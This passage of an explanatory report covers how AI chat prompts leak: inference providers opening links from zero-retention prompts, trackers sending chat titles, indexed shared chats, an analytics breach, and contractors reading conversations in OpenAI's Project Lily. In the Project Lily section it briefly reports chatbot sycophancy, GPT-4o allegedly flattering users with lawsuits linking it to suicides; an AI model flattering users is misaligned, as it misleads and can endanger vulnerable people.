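Moore's team also reported that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October, and in about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection".

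The share may be higher because private prompts travelled by different routes or at different times, rather than because the laboratory took a special interest in them. But a setting that worked should have lowered the share, and there is no sign that it did.

Some of these prompts went to American hosting companies that resell the laboratory's models, and the same system still opened the links. A customer who chose an American company to keep data out of China could have been wrong about where the prompt would end up.

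Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the whole link must have taken it from a stored copy.

People at the company may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, which would explain why several colleagues opened the link at once. But they could only open it because the company still had it more than three weeks later. KBY Technologies takes this as evidence that the company had stored the full prompt, but the company would only have needed to keep a list of links taken from prompts.

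Dragos did not name the laboratory in its original account. *MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026) later cited a Reuters report that Dragos had identified the company as MiniMax. By then, OpenRouter had emailed customers a warning about it. According to the Korean news article *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), the email said third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models and the models' answers. Test links had been accessed 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them, and OpenRouter advised customers to replace their keys.

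MiniMax responded in a notice on 24 November, saying that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some of the requests other companies forwarded to it, saved the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that some of these requests were marked ZDR, according to the summary of the notice in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. The company said it had recorded only links and internet addresses, and had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders in the requests it checked. It deleted the recorded links and switched off the system on the forwarding routes it had confirmed.

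The explanation is plausible. Security software often opens links to check for malicious pages, and in Dragos's tests, large American providers also opened links after a request. A delay of two to five days is long for a safety check, but a system that checks links in batches could cause it.

The ZDR promise was still broken, however. A system has to store a link to open it days later, and MiniMax has admitted storing links from ZDR requests. A link can also be as sensitive as the text around it. Many people share photo albums and documents through links that work for anyone who has them, so a system that opens such a link can fetch the contents.

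Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious than MiniMax. It told customers who had used three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to check their prompts and answers for passwords, keys and private links.

Chinese law does little to protect foreign customers here. Since August 2023, rules on generative AI have barred providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user, but the rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

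### What OpenRouter changed

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of endpoints that had leaked. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might have been affected.

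The company had not named the three providers by 1 December. Dragos has not named the three that attackers broke into, and neither company has said whether they are the same three. Customers therefore can't tell from the announcements alone which providers to avoid. OpenRouter links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI, but says some affected providers have published nothing.

Before the experiment, OpenRouter told customers that its ZDR setting would ensure their prompts went only to providers that do not store data. Yet its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reads, "We do not control, and are not responsible for, LLMs' [large language models'] handling" of what users enter. The setting chose among providers, and customers had to trust each one to keep its promises.

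OpenRouter now plans to run its own ongoing canary tests and to look for providers that forward requests to other companies. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status must pass checks before getting it back. Canary tests would have a good chance of catching another system like MiniMax's, which opened links in more than half of the prompts. They are less suited to catching a provider that stores prompts without using anything in them.

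### How strong the evidence is

Dragos sells security services, and the full title of Moore's article tells companies that their AI suppliers need canaries. The company benefits if readers are alarmed. It published its findings without naming the providers, so outsiders can't check most of the findings.

Other companies have nevertheless confirmed parts of Dragos's account, to their own disadvantage. OpenRouter investigated and dropped three of its suppliers. MiniMax admitted opening links from ZDR requests, and Together AI reported finding researchers' decoys among its stolen samples. Dragos is still the only source for the claims about the marketplace sellers, the single attacker inside two providers and the copying at the front door.

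A login attempt with a planted password shows that someone had the password and wanted to use it, but a visit to a planted link shows only that some system had the link. Counting every opened link as a person reading a private prompt would greatly exaggerate the results, especially those for MiniMax.

The results also do not show how often prompts leak across the industry. Dragos tested services that developers connect to their own software, and the thieves it caught were looking for cloud keys. It did not sample ordinary people using consumer apps. The published findings do not show that attackers stole conversations from the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps.

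### When an app resells other companies' models

The results matter most to people who use an app, such as Chat & Ask AI, that relies on other companies' models. The developer of such an app may send prompts through a router, which exposes them to the same risks as Dragos's bait. The experiment does not show how many consumer apps do this.

A breach at Fireworks AI, another inference provider, affected an app's users. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the provider disclosed its second security incident in November 2026, and that the incident had exposed some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking app.

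Users of such an app usually can't choose the router's privacy settings, because the developer controls them. By default, OpenRouter allows requests to go to providers that may store data. To exclude those providers, the developer has to change a setting or restrict requests to ZDR endpoints. Opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them, so an app can truthfully say that nobody trains on its users' chats even though a provider keeps them.

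Dragos recommends that developers choose their inference providers themselves and avoid reseller marketplaces. Developers can also plant their own canaries. For people who do not write software, the equivalent advice is to give sensitive material directly to the company that provides the service. That company may still share data with others under agreements, and analytics scripts on its chat page may send data elsewhere.

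A consumer is also less likely than Dragos to find out about a theft. An attacker who tries a stolen cloud key leaves a record in the account the key opens. Copying the woman's question about her tablets and her court hearing would leave no such record, so she would depend on the provider to notice the breach and tell the app's developer, and on the developer to tell her.

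## Trackers, shared links and an analytics supplier: leaks through the chat page

Using a vendor directly avoids resellers and routers, but the chat page may still run other companies' code, including trackers. Website owners add trackers to count visitors and learn which advertisements bring in customers. A tracker on a shop's website might report that a visitor looked at a page about running shoes, while one on a chat page might report a summary of the visitor's medical question.

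In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Paschalis Bekos and colleagues at Stony Brook University in New York tested the websites of 42 chat platforms between 6 and 20 May 2026. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to other companies' trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

### How a page title becomes a leak

Most chat platforms give each conversation its own page and web address. After the first prompt, the platform generates a short title that sums up the question and shows it in the list of past chats. This title usually also becomes the web page's title, which the browser displays on its tab.

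Trackers such as Google Analytics, which counts visits, and Meta's Pixel, which measures advertising, routinely read page titles on any website that installs them, so they can pick up the title of a chat without special settings. Bekos and colleagues therefore regard the collection as inadvertent. The vendors had installed ordinary website tools without allowing for what a chat page contains.

Some trackers collect more than the title. Microsoft Clarity records visits so that the website's owner can replay them, and it collects the text on the page, including what the user types in the prompt box. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it captured the prompt before the platform had generated a title. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, so any tracker that recorded the address also got the prompt. For each prompt submitted, You.com's page sent Google an average of 92 requests containing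 it.

### Tying each leak to an action

The researchers first used a browser that recorded everything each page sent out. They created an account, asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist, and moved between the two conversations. On health platforms they described symptoms of anxiety, and on legal platforms they asked about immigration status. They then searched the outgoing requests for their prompts, chat titles and email addresses.

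Recorded traffic can show that a chat's title went to Google, but not which of several actions sent it. It also can't show how the tracker obtained the title, because two trackers can read a page in different ways and send identical requests. A test that stops after one prompt can miss a leak, because the title may not exist yet when the tracker first sends data.

The researchers then used VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs how each script on a page uses browser features. The log shows which script read the title, where on the page the title was and how the script sent it. They ran a separate session for each of five actions: submitting a prompt, opening an older chat, deleting a chat, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. Comparing the sessions showed which action caused each leak.

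Of the general-purpose platforms that leaked, nine sent trackers the title of an older chat when the user returned to it. Rereading last month's conversation about a diagnosis could therefore send its title to a tracker. Six of the nine also sent a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

### Which platforms did worst

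| Kind of platform | Tested | Sent titles | Sent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Education | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Legal | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Health | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The "Tested" column adds up to 43 because iAsk is listed twice, under education and, for a companion mode that offers emotional support, under health. The totals of 21 and nine also include it twice.

Education platforms had the highest leak rate, with about 24% of their requests to trackers containing a title, a prompt or an email address, compared with 9% for legal platforms and 3% for health platforms. One site, SciSpace, accounted for roughly 80% of the leaking requests in education, so the education figure describes the sites studied better than education platforms in general.

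Of the seven health services, only iAsk's companion mode sent titles or prompts. The paper is inconsistent about legal platforms. Its text mentions leaked prompts about a user's immigration status, but its table of results lists only titles.

The 21 platforms that sent titles included ChatGPT and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, but not Claude, Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. The researchers usually ran only one session for each set-up, which the paper's reviewers criticised. They also tested only from the eastern United States and accepted all tracking, so results might differ for users who are elsewhere or who refuse cookies.

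### How an email address adds a name

Of the 21 platforms, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. On 15 of them, the same company received both the address and something from the conversation.

Suppose the woman who asked about her tablets and her court hearing had used one of those 15. A tracker recognises a returning browser by a cookie, a small piece of data that it stores there. In this invented example, the company behind the tracker receives two reports:

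| What she does | Number in the cookie | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Creates an account | 4471 | anna.berg@example.com |
| Opens her chat | 4471 | "Dizziness from tablets and driving to court" |

The report from the sign-up page shows only that Anna Berg has joined a chat platform, and the report from the chat page shows only that somebody feels dizzy and is going to court. The cookie number links the two reports, so the company can connect the health problem and the court case to Anna's name, even though she never typed it into the chat.

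Many platforms send a hash of the email address, a string of characters calculated from it. A hash is hard to turn back into an address, but the same address always produces the same hash. An advertising company can therefore hash the addresses it already knows and look for a match (Cornelißen, 2026, *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*).

The connection was easier to make on some platforms than on others. Three sent the email address and the conversation data in the same request. One of them, AI Lawyer, sent the user's email address and the title of the legal question to Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Five sent them in separate requests that shared an identifier, as in Anna's case. On the other seven, the company receiving the data would have had to match the requests using a less certain clue, such as the IP address they came from. The researchers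 saw only what left the browser, so they can't tell whether any company made the match.

### What the vendors did when told

ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers before the researchers submitted their paper. The researchers notified the other platforms, and TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings to stop the leak. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the report to their teams, while Genspark and ChatOn only acknowledged it. The paper mentions no reply from the rest.

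Legal pressure may have contributed to the removals. Users filed class actions over trackers against Perplexity in March 2026 and against OpenAI in May. Perplexity stopped sending the addresses of chats to Meta on 3 April, days after being sued.

Several of the leaking platforms say in their privacy policies that they do not sell users' data or share it for targeted advertising, but advertising trackers on their pages were collecting chat titles. If this breaks that promise, it is provider misconduct even if the vendor did not know what its trackers collected.

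### The Madrid study and what counts as a leak

In May 2026, researchers at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid announced their first results from studying the same problem in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity (*Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*). All four used trackers from companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok, which could receive chat titles or links along with identifiers.

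In September, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to the websites of nine assistants and eight of their Android apps. Every assistant contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed links, titles, prompts or screenshots.

Claude appears only in the Madrid results because the researchers there counted a link to a chat as a leak, whereas those at Stony Brook looked only for titles, prompts and email addresses. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Claude's website was one of five that passed on links to conversations.

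A leaked link is far more serious if strangers can open it. On Claude and ChatGPT, only the user can open the link to a chat they have not shared. On Grok, anyone with the link could read the chat by default. The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, therefore called the May report "framed more dramatically than its strongest evidence supports", since a leaked link could give access to the text only on Grok and in some Perplexity set-ups. This fairly corrects any suggestion that Claude was sending whole conversations to advertisers, but leaked titles are no less serious, because a title can reveal a chat's subject without anyone opening it.

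The two teams also defined third parties differently. The Stony Brook team did not count data sharing within the vendor's own group of companies. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Madrid team counted Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties even for Google's own assistant, Gemini. The Madrid team therefore found that Gemini passed chat titles to third parties, while the Stony Brook team did not.

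The definitions do not explain why Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, sent titles only in the Madrid tests. Those tests took place in Spain, and a website may load different trackers in different countries.

Results can also change within weeks. *Tracking Conversations*, an April 2026 audit of 20 chatbots, found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the full text of conversations to Microsoft. In May the Stony Brook researchers found Genspark and ChatOn sending out only titles, and SeaArt sending out neither titles nor prompts.

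Neither team has evidence that a tracking company read anyone's chats. The Madrid researchers placed test links in Grok conversations and, as Cornelißen reports, recorded 70 visits from 14 countries over the following hours and days. As with the links that Dragos planted, a visit does not prove that a person read the conversation. It also does not show that a tracker had passed the link on.

### Shared chats in search engines

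A share button copies a conversation to a web page that anyone with the link can open. The user may only want to send the chat to one friend or to their own email address, but search engines follow links across the web and add the pages they find to their results unless a website's owner tells them not to.

In August 2025, search engines listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. When users clicked the share button, Grok's website automatically published the link it created and left it open to search engines, without warning them. Two users whom Forbes contacted had not known that their chats were public.

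OpenAI had already withdrawn a similar feature. ChatGPT users had to choose to make a shared chat discoverable, and OpenAI warned them that it might appear in search results. Even so, Google listed more than 4,500 of these chats, some highly personal. OpenAI said the feature "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". The lower number suggests that asking first helps, although nobody has published how many chats people shared on each service.

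xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan. By Cornelißen's account, the Madrid researchers told the company about Grok's open links in April 2026 and had received no reply by September, when the links were still public by default. Removing the trackers from Grok's pages closed one path by which a stranger could obtain a link, but it did not lock the chats.

Shared Claude chats appeared in Google results in July 2026 when a Reddit user searched for pages at the address Claude uses for them. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reported at least 200. Anthropic said it does not give search engines a list of shared chats and that the links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". Some users had probably posted their links on a forum or social network, where search engines found them.

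A technical mistake made this worse. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, found that Anthropic had marked the shared pages with an instruction not to list them in search results, but had also blocked Google's web crawler from opening them. The crawler therefore could not read the instruction, and Google could still list any address it found elsewhere.

The results soon disappeared from Google. Horne (2026) writes in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that users can find and disable their shared links under "Shared Chats" in Claude's privacy settings. Disabling a link does not delete copies that other people or web archives have already made.

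The Madrid researchers also found trackers from nine outside companies on shared chat pages across the nine assistants. These trackers could read the whole conversation. Grok's shared pages sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok.

### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025, thieves stole data collected through trackers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for API customers, the businesses and developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

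Knutsson reports for Fox News that Mixpanel detected an attack by fraudulent text message on 8 November. The next day the attackers entered its systems and exported OpenAI's data. Mixpanel did not tell OpenAI until 25 November, and OpenAI says it stopped using Mixpanel the following day.

The attackers took names, email addresses, organisation numbers, approximate locations and details of customers' browsers. They did not get any chats, passwords, payment details or API keys (the codes that give software access to OpenAI's models). The main danger was fraud, since a false billing notice is more convincing if it quotes the customer's real organisation number.

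The harm depended on what OpenAI had let Mixpanel collect. In the Stony Brook tests six months later, Writesonic was sending Mixpanel users' email addresses and material from their conversations. A thief who copied that data could have connected people's names to their questions.

### What browser settings can stop

| Leak | Refusing cookies | Using a tracker blocker |
|---|---|---|
| A tracker in the page reads a title or prompt | Stops it on some websites | Usually stops it |
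| The vendor's server forwards data to advertisers | Stops it on Claude | Does not stop it |
| A phone app sends data to a tracker | No effect in the browser | No effect in the browser |
| A search engine lists a shared chat | No effect | No effect |
| Thieves take data that a supplier already has | No effect | No effect |

A tracker blocker is a browser extension, or a feature built into some browsers, that blocks code from known tracking companies. According to Bekos and colleagues, blocking the scripts would have prevented the leaks they observed.

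A tracker blocker can't stop data sent from the vendor's own server, which is how Grok sent chat links and titles to Meta and TikTok. Claude's website reported users' activity to eleven advertising platforms through an Anthropic address that blockers do not treat as a tracker. It did this only after users accepted all cookies, so refusing them protects against this reporting.

Refusing cookies is less reliable elsewhere. In the Madrid tests, trackers on four of the nine assistants continued to collect data after a refusal. Rijo reports that 80.8% of all third-party services remained active, but this is weak evidence about chats because the team also counted OneTrust, which runs cookie banners. The problem extends beyond AI companies. A March 2026 audit by webXray, reported by TechSpot, found that 55% of websites set cookies after users had declined them. Google, Microsoft and Meta dispute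 its findings.

A private browsing window deletes cookies when the user closes it, but a tracker can still read the title while it is open, and signing in can reveal the user's email address again. The Madrid researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, so their results don't show that paying for a subscription helps.

Browser settings do not affect phone apps. Perplexity's Android app sent the text users typed to Wingify, a company that helps developers test their products. Microsoft's Copilot app sent a tracking company the phone's advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise a phone across different apps. Android users can delete this ID in the phone's settings, but an app can still send what they type. Using the assistant in a browser with a tracker blocker gives the user more control than using the app.

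## Project Lily: contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Trackers and public links expose conversations to people the vendor did not choose. Vendors also pay people to read conversations, and their terms allow this, so a stranger can read a user's words without any theft, fault or broken rule.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's answers. Project Lily is the internal name for this work. Cox had seen instruction guides, the contractors' workplace chat on Slack, the rating system and several users' prompts. He quoted none of the prompts, to protect his sources, but users' text had already gone further than OpenAI intended when it reached him.

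### What a reviewer does and sees

A reviewer opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees a prompt that a real person typed. The reviewer reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises a set of answers from ChatGPT.

*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) reports that reviewers evaluate four answers to each prompt. They mark at least three passages in each answer, explain what is good or bad about them, and score the answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement). A reviewer therefore has to write at least 12 comments on one prompt, which requires reading it closely.

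If a reviewer were assigned the question about the tablets and Thursday's hearing, they might write, "User wants to know whether she can drive to court while a new medicine makes her dizzy." That summary would be another record of her health and her court case.

According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers look for faults such as condescension, emojis, typical AI phrasing and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). ChatGPT may write that it found information, but not "as a chef, I like to...". Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. One reviewer called the job, which paid more than $50 an hour, "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted each other.

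The dashboard leaves out the username, but a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt. It describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live, so a reviewer can learn things the user never mentioned in the conversation under review. In some of the prompts Cox saw, the user asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself.

### How the privacy filter works

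OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter before contractors see them. Privacy Filter is a small AI model that finds personal details in text so that software can mask them. OpenAI has also released a version that anyone can download.

Older tools search for fixed patterns, such as a row of digits that looks like a phone number. Privacy Filter also uses the surrounding words to help distinguish a private person's details from public information. It labels the whole text in one pass and groups the labels into passages. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

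OpenAI's example is an email from Maya Chen to Jordan about a product launch. Masking removes both names, the launch date, the project file number, and Maya's email address and phone number. It leaves the rest of the message, including the subject line about planning for the second quarter. A colleague working on the launch could probably still tell who wrote it, though a stranger could not.

On a standard test, after OpenAI corrected mistakes in the test's labels, the filter found 98.08% of the personal details and missed about two in every hundred. Of the passages it masked, 96.79% were personal. If a conversation contains ten personal details and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. In practice, the misses may not be independent, because a filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss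 it every time it appears. The misses would then be concentrated in fewer conversations.

The filter may do worse on text unlike its training data. In one specialised test, its F1 score rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it further on that kind of text. OpenAI uses an adapted version internally, so the published scores do not measure how well the filter works on ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI says Privacy Filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references to private people. It can also mask too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts, and its accuracy may vary with the language, the script and local naming customs. OpenAI states that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and that human review remains important in legal, medical and financial work. Someone may therefore have to read the most sensitive conversations to check that the filter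 has masked the private details.

OpenAI's guide also tells contractors to escalate any task where personal information gets through, but by then they have already read it.

### Why removing the username is not enough

Many revealing facts fall outside the filter's eight categories. The invented memory notes about the island vet contain no name, address or account number, so even a perfect filter could leave nearly all of them in place. A summary of a user's memories can also combine revealing facts, even when the prompt below it reveals little.

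A contractor could copy such facts into AI tools like those Wen and Li used to identify interviewees. This would break OpenAI's confidentiality rules, but removing the username would not prevent it.

A reviewer might also recognise someone by chance. With hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of millions of users, this is unlikely for most people. The risk is higher for a politician or anyone else whose circumstances are widely known.

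### What the companies told users

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer at first, then pointed to a help page after the article came out.

Miranda overstated the case in writing that OpenAI had never explicitly told users about human readers. In June 2026, three months before the article, OpenAI's help page already had a section headed "Authorized human access to content". The page also stated that OpenAI might send "select portions of content" to service providers for data annotation (labelling and rating data).

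OpenAI has since revised the page. 凤凰网's *你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！官方承认 删了也没用* (2026), a Chinese news report, claimed that the revised text did not mention human review. But the version online in early December does mention it, and lists service providers among those who may read chats to improve models.

Still, few users would have expected Project Lily from this description. OpenAI mentions a "limited number" of authorised people, but Cox found hundreds of contractors, some of whom read whole conversations. Users also had to look in the help centre to find it. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that ChatGPT's users don't know that people read their chats.

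Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does this for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and it removes account identifiers first. Google gives the plainest notice of the three companies, telling Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

### The case for human review

Reviewers can find faults that users do not report. For example, a user who enjoys flattery may give a flattering answer a thumbs up, and training a model on such ratings could make it flatter users more. A paid reviewer has no personal stake in the conversation and can mark the answer down.

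Several lawsuits claim that the sycophancy of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, contributed to users' suicides. Courts have yet to establish this in the cases Cox cites, but the allegation explains why OpenAI would pay people to look for flattery. The conversations in which flattery could do the most harm may also be the most private, such as those of a lonely or suicidal user.

OpenAI could give reviewers invented prompts, but these may miss problems that their writers didn't think of. It could also ask users for permission to review particular chats. The 300 paid volunteers who shared their ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* show that some people will agree. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people who expect a reader may leave out the embarrassing parts.

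These are good reasons to review some real conversations, but they do not justify keeping the practice obscure. If the app clearly asked for permission, OpenAI would lose some prompts from people who refused, but the others could decide what to type knowing that contractors might read it. It is hard to see why judging tone should often require a summary of the user's earlier activities. A reviewer might need one to decide whether a personalised answer suits the user, but not to notice that an answer has too many emojis.

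### What the training setting turns off

ChatGPT users can opt out of model improvement under "Data controls" in the settings, or through OpenAI's privacy portal. This should keep their new conversations out of Project Lily, but the other kinds of review that OpenAI lists continue:

| Reason for opening a chat | Possible after opting out? |
|---|---|
| Improving models, as in Project Lily | Not for new chats, unless the user gives feedback on an answer |
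| Investigating abuse or a security incident | Yes |
| Providing support or fixing a fault | Yes |
| Handling a legal matter | Yes |

Users who have opted out of training can easily overlook that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down still lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation. Someone who reports one bad answer in a long conversation about a divorce could therefore make all of it available for training.

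The opt-out also does not apply to conversations OpenAI has already used. Deleting an old chat may not remove it from a review set either, because OpenAI's deletion rule exempts de-identified copies.

If the user saves a temporary chat to the history, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting. OpenAI may also keep temporary chats for a time for safety purposes, so it can still check them for abuse.

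Safety review is separate from Project Lily. OpenAI has announced that people may read chats when its systems detect a user planning to hurt others, and no privacy setting turns this off. Staff can also open conversations without a permitted reason, and preventing that depends on screening and access controls, not users' settings.

### The European duty to tell people first

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to inform people about who will receive their personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB that this duty applies even if the recipient cannot tell whose data it is.

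The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which its privacy notice had not mentioned. After complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, found that the agency should have told people about Deloitte. The agency objected that Deloitte could not identify who wrote the comments.

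The court held that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, before any transfer, and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. The agency could still connect the codes with people's names, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could work out who they were. The court also accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. This can reduce the recipient's obligations, but it does not release the organisation that collected the data from its own.

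The case concerned a privacy law for EU institutions, which imposes the same duty as the GDPR. Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations. OpenAI knows which account a prompt came from, so its duty to European users does not depend on whether a contractor can recognise them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI met that duty. The GDPR allows a company to name categories of recipients instead of listing every firm, and OpenAI could point to its references to "trusted service providers". A regulator would have to decide whether that wording was clear enough and whether users were likely to see it. National regulators can fine companies that break the GDPR, and Italy's has already fined OpenAI €15 million in another case.

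### A lawsuit over review by "strangers"

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action in the United States accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

Cox gives no total for the conversations reviewed, but a rough calculation using assumed contractor numbers and workloads suggests that the claim of millions is possible. If 300 contractors each reviewed 20 prompts a day for 250 working days, they would review 1.5 million prompts a year. Even if every prompt came from a different person, that would be at most about one in 600 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. Frequent users would be more likely than average to have a prompt reviewed.

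OpenAI argued in an earlier privacy case that a user had consented by accepting its terms. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose prompts to third parties. If OpenAI uses the same defence against the new suit, the court may have to decide whether consent to disclosure in general covers contractors reading a conversation.

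### Names and photographs in Meta's AI chats

A year before the Project Lily report, contractors for Meta described seeing users' unmasked personal details. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four of them. They worked through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI.

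The contractors had seen real names, phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbots. Some users talked to the AI as if to a friend or romantic partner, and sent it selfies or explicit photographs. The contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies. Four accounts are too few to establish how common such data was overall, but the contractors' experience with other clients makes their comparison somewhat credible.

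Meta replied that it limits what personal information contractors see and gives them rules for handling it. It added that contractors working to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, as its privacy policies allow. At least some of what the contractors reported may therefore have been part of their job. A tool like Privacy Filter works only on text, so it could not hide faces in photographs.

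Human review is older than today's chatbots. Smith recalls 2019 reports that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and that thousands of people were reviewing clips from Amazon's Alexa. Chatbot users at least choose to type their questions, but a microphone can start recording by accident, and a camera can record people who never chose to use the product.

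### Smart-glasses footage at Sama in Nairobi

In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers about video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which they labelled to help Meta's AI learn to recognise what the glasses record. The glasses have a camera and connect to Meta's AI assistant, and Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that the workers had seen people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details.

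Meta had not anonymised the footage, so the workers could see faces and personal documents. They had no way to flag a video they thought someone had made without consent, and they risked their jobs if they refused the work. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its reviewers to escalate personal information.

According to its privacy policy, Meta uses footage for AI training if the person wearing the glasses has opted in to sharing it. A partner undressing in the same room has not agreed to this. A small light shows that the camera is on, but not that someone in another country may watch the recording.

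Less than two months after the newspapers published the story, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. That figure is not a count of the people who had watched intimate footage.

Meta said the contract ended because Sama did not meet its standards, but would not say which standards or when it had assessed Sama against them. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers for speaking out and of enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta has not responded to that accusation.

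The timing fits Wambalo's explanation but does not prove it. Meta might have found real problems at Sama when it looked into the newspapers' reports, but it has not described any, so outsiders cannot check. Whatever the reason, reviewers elsewhere may now be more reluctant to talk to journalists, especially as Sama's contracts typically included confidentiality agreements. Users would then be less likely to learn what reviewers see.

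Regulators responded before the contract ended. In early March the UK's data protection regulator called the Swedish report "concerning" and asked Meta how it processes and reviews the footage. Kenya's regulator opened an investigation. In the United States, a law firm filed a proposed class action accusing Meta of false advertising for marketing the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you".

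## Staff who look without permission: the Ring case and what vetting can do

The contractors on Project Lily had OpenAI's permission to read users' prompts, but some insiders open strangers' records without permission, for personal reasons. A well-documented example comes from Ring, which makes doorbells and home cameras that save video on the company's servers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sued Ring in May 2023 over events mostly from 2017 and 2018. The FTC says Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, so the worst of the known spying happened before Amazon owned it. Ring settled without a trial and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

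### Who could open the videos

Ring has sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, and customers put them in bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos before September 2017. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 it placed no restrictions on staff downloading, keeping or sharing them.

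Few of these people needed so much access. A customer service agent helping one customer could also watch thousands of others who had never asked for help. An engineer working on Ring's outdoor floodlight camera could watch recordings from inside bedrooms.
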